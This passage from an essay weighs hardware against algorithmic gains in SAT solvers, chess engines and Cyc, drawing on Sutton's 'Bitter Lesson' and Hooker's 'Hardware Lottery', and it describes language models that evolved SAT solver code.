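Both claims fit these data because they use different measures. Kim and colleagues use the competition's score, which counts each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds. On the 2022 problems, MiniSat scores 6,654 seconds and the 2022 version of Kissat scores 3,584, a 1.9-fold improvement. The improvement is 2.1-fold on the 2021 problems and 2.3-fold on the 2020 problems, so "about twice" is a fair description of the change in score. The number of problems solved rose by a factor of between 1.9 and 3.1.

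But neither measure shows how much faster the solvers became. Penalties for unsolved problems make up 95% of MiniSat's score on the 2022 problems and 83% of Kissat's. If MiniSat needed a year for a problem that Kissat solves in a minute, its score would still count only 10,000 seconds for that problem. A problem that neither solver solves adds the same penalty to both scores and pulls their ratio towards one. Measuring the real speed-up would require letting MiniSat run until it finished, which on some problems might take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

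The same score also makes GaloisSAT's 8.4-fold gain over Kissat look large. Kissat averaged 1,471 seconds on the formulas with a solution, but 1,229 of those seconds were penalties for 22 formulas it didn't finish. GaloisSAT finished them all and so had no penalties. Kim and colleagues compare this result with two decades of progress, but an improvement in the score means something quite different when almost no formulas remain unsolved. GaloisSAT solved 14% more formulas than Kissat, while the 2022 winner solved at least 91% more than MiniSat.

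Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have an interest in showing progress, because they develop competition solvers and help run the competition. Developers also tune new solvers on past competition problems. Such tuning can't fully explain the results, because the newest solvers also did best on the 2022 problems, which none of them had been tested on during development.

Better evidence against a general claim of progress comes from MaxSAT, a close relative of SAT in which the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that found no improvement over MiniSat from the winning solvers of 2016 to 2020, except on two families of problems. Improvements in SAT solving therefore don't always carry over to MaxSAT.

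### Chess engines on old and new hardware

Chess gives a longer record of how computing power affects search. Thompson and colleagues compared the computing power used by chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, so a thousandfold increase corresponds to 726. A player with that lead should score about 98% of the available game points against the weaker one.

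In this analysis, differences in computing power account for 88% of the differences in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithms. But newer programs usually had both faster computers and better algorithms, so the data can't separate the two causes cleanly. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern program would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special-purpose processors.

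Changing the hardware and the software separately gives a very different split of the gains between them. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a test of the 2013 and 2021 versions of the engine Stockfish. A good desktop processor could examine about 10 million positions per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021. The old version gained 189 Elo points with eight times the computation, but it needed about 32 times the computation to match the new version.

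The post concludes that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress over those eight years. That range seems too high, because the post compares the hardware gain with the gap between the two versions on equal hardware, which is only the software gain. Counting doublings gives a better estimate. Hardware supplied three (8 = 2³) and software the equivalent of five (32 = 2⁵), so hardware accounts for about three-eighths of the total, provided that the new version benefits from each doubling about as much as the old one. The test used only games of 30 seconds or less, so the split may be different in longer ones.

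An old program can also be too weak to compete with a modern one, even on modern hardware. The post describes a 1,000-game match on a modern computer in which Rebel 6.0, from one of the strongest chess engine families of the 1990s, lost every game to Stockfish 14.

Some of Stockfish's software gain came from learning. Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions while still searching through the moves. A program can therefore use the same hardware for both search and learned evaluation, and the two together can do better than either alone.

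### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years, AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and a more general method overtakes the program by using much more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

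Sutton's essay argues against hand-built knowledge, not symbolic AI as a whole. It names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and Deep Blue won mainly by searching. Symbolic AI has used a great deal of hand-built knowledge, but a SAT solver needs hardly any. A CDCL solver has no built-in knowledge of chip design or timetables, and it treats formulas from both in much the same way.

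The solver data support Sutton's view that general search methods benefit from faster computers, and the best methods benefited most. The data give less support to the idea that computing power was the main cause of progress. On SAT problems, twenty years of better algorithms helped at least as much as twenty years of better hardware, and the Stockfish test also favours software. Sutton could reply that researchers who look for better general methods are following his essay's advice. That is reasonable, but the lesson then predicts less, because knowing that computing will get cheaper doesn't help anyone work out a method like clause learning.

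More computing helps a search without limit, but with a branching factor of 3, every extra level triples the computing needed. Go shows how much learning can help with this. By Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate, AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing to beat a top Go player in 2016 as Deep Blue had used at chess. It also used trained networks to choose promising moves, so it could ignore most of the others. A CDCL solver learns too, but it normally discards the clauses it has learned when it moves on to an unrelated problem.

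In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, so its success doesn't prove it better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had most of the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks did well only after GPUs, originally developed for video games, made training fast enough.

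Some evidence suggests that symbolic AI has been unlucky in this way. Much of a GPU's chip area goes to matrix units that unification can't use. Software matters too, since GPU engines for Datalog became much faster than CPU engines only after researchers redesigned the GPU versions. A method may look unsuited to a chip only because few people have worked on running it there.

However, symbolic AI was also lucky in its hardware for a long time. CPUs suit programs that follow pointers and make many decisions, and they improved very quickly until the early 2000s. The modern solvers managed 94 problems on the older computer and 191 on the newer one, which shows how much such programs could gain. Symbolic programs became far better at chess and at checking chip designs, but they still couldn't hold a conversation or describe a photograph. Unsuitable hardware is a weak explanation for those failures,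 since CPUs suited these programs well.

A supporter of Hooker's view could answer that symbolic AI has never had computing power comparable to that used for neural networks. Developers train a large neural network on thousands of GPUs, while the time-leap experiment compares one ordinary processor with another. This is the best reason not to rule out the hardware explanation. Nobody has spent a similar amount on hardware and software for logic, and even the Fifth Generation project had a small budget compared with the cost of today's AI data centres. But extra computing would have helped only if the programs had known enough about the world to use it.

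### Whether symbolic AI lacked knowledge more than speed

Expert systems of the 1980s could do well in one narrow field but fail badly just outside it. The water-supply program has the same weakness. If the pipe to the school freezes, the program will still conclude that the spring supplies the school, even on a faster computer, because no rule mentions frost.

*HEPP*, a short Foresight Institute post on human-equivalent processing power, points out that search and many other AI methods can run in parallel. It concludes that the hardware for AI already exists and that people should get to work on the software, but it offers no measurements.

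Cyc is the largest test of whether people could supply by hand the common sense that other programs lacked. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and over nearly four decades its staff entered millions of statements, such as that people can't be in two places at once. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for particular tasks, but it never reached the general understanding that Lenat hoped for. Computers became thousands of times faster during those years. If speed had been the main obstacle, Cyc should have improved dramatically even without much new knowledge, but there is little sign that it did.

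Cyc did have trouble with speed, though. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat explained that general theorem proving was too slow on such a large collection of statements. Cyc's developers wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to get around this. Cyc's disappointing results show that extra speed didn't make up for its other problems, but not that speed was irrelevant.

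Language models may now be able to write the rules. They have learned much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff typed in, and they can turn a page of text into formal statements in seconds. They can also improve the programs that reason with the rules. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that improved SAT solvers, starting with five from 2024. One language model planned changes and another edited tens of thousands of lines of code. After each round, 800 computing nodes tested the result.

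After about 70 rounds, the best new solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues used only 2024 problems during development. Chips that run language models can thus help a symbolic program without running any of its logic. Human knowledge still helped, since agents that started without human-written guidelines consistently did worse.

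This success doesn't carry over directly to common sense. A computer can measure a solver's speed and check its proofs. Yu and colleagues' system automatically rejected four versions that failed correctness checks and nine that had become much slower. But no program can similarly check whether a rule about frost or families is true. A prover can find two rules that contradict each other, but it can't determine which one is wrong. If 99% of the rules are correct and the errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on 20 rules has an 82% chance of resting only on correct ones. With 100 rules, the chance is 37%.

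More rules can also make the search harder. If a language model added enough rules to raise the branching factor from 2 to 3, a search of a million steps would reach a depth of about 12.6 instead of 19.9. The prover would need to run more than 3,000 times faster to reach the original depth in the same time. If language models make rules easy to produce, fast hardware could matter more to symbolic AI than it did when people had to write every rule by hand.
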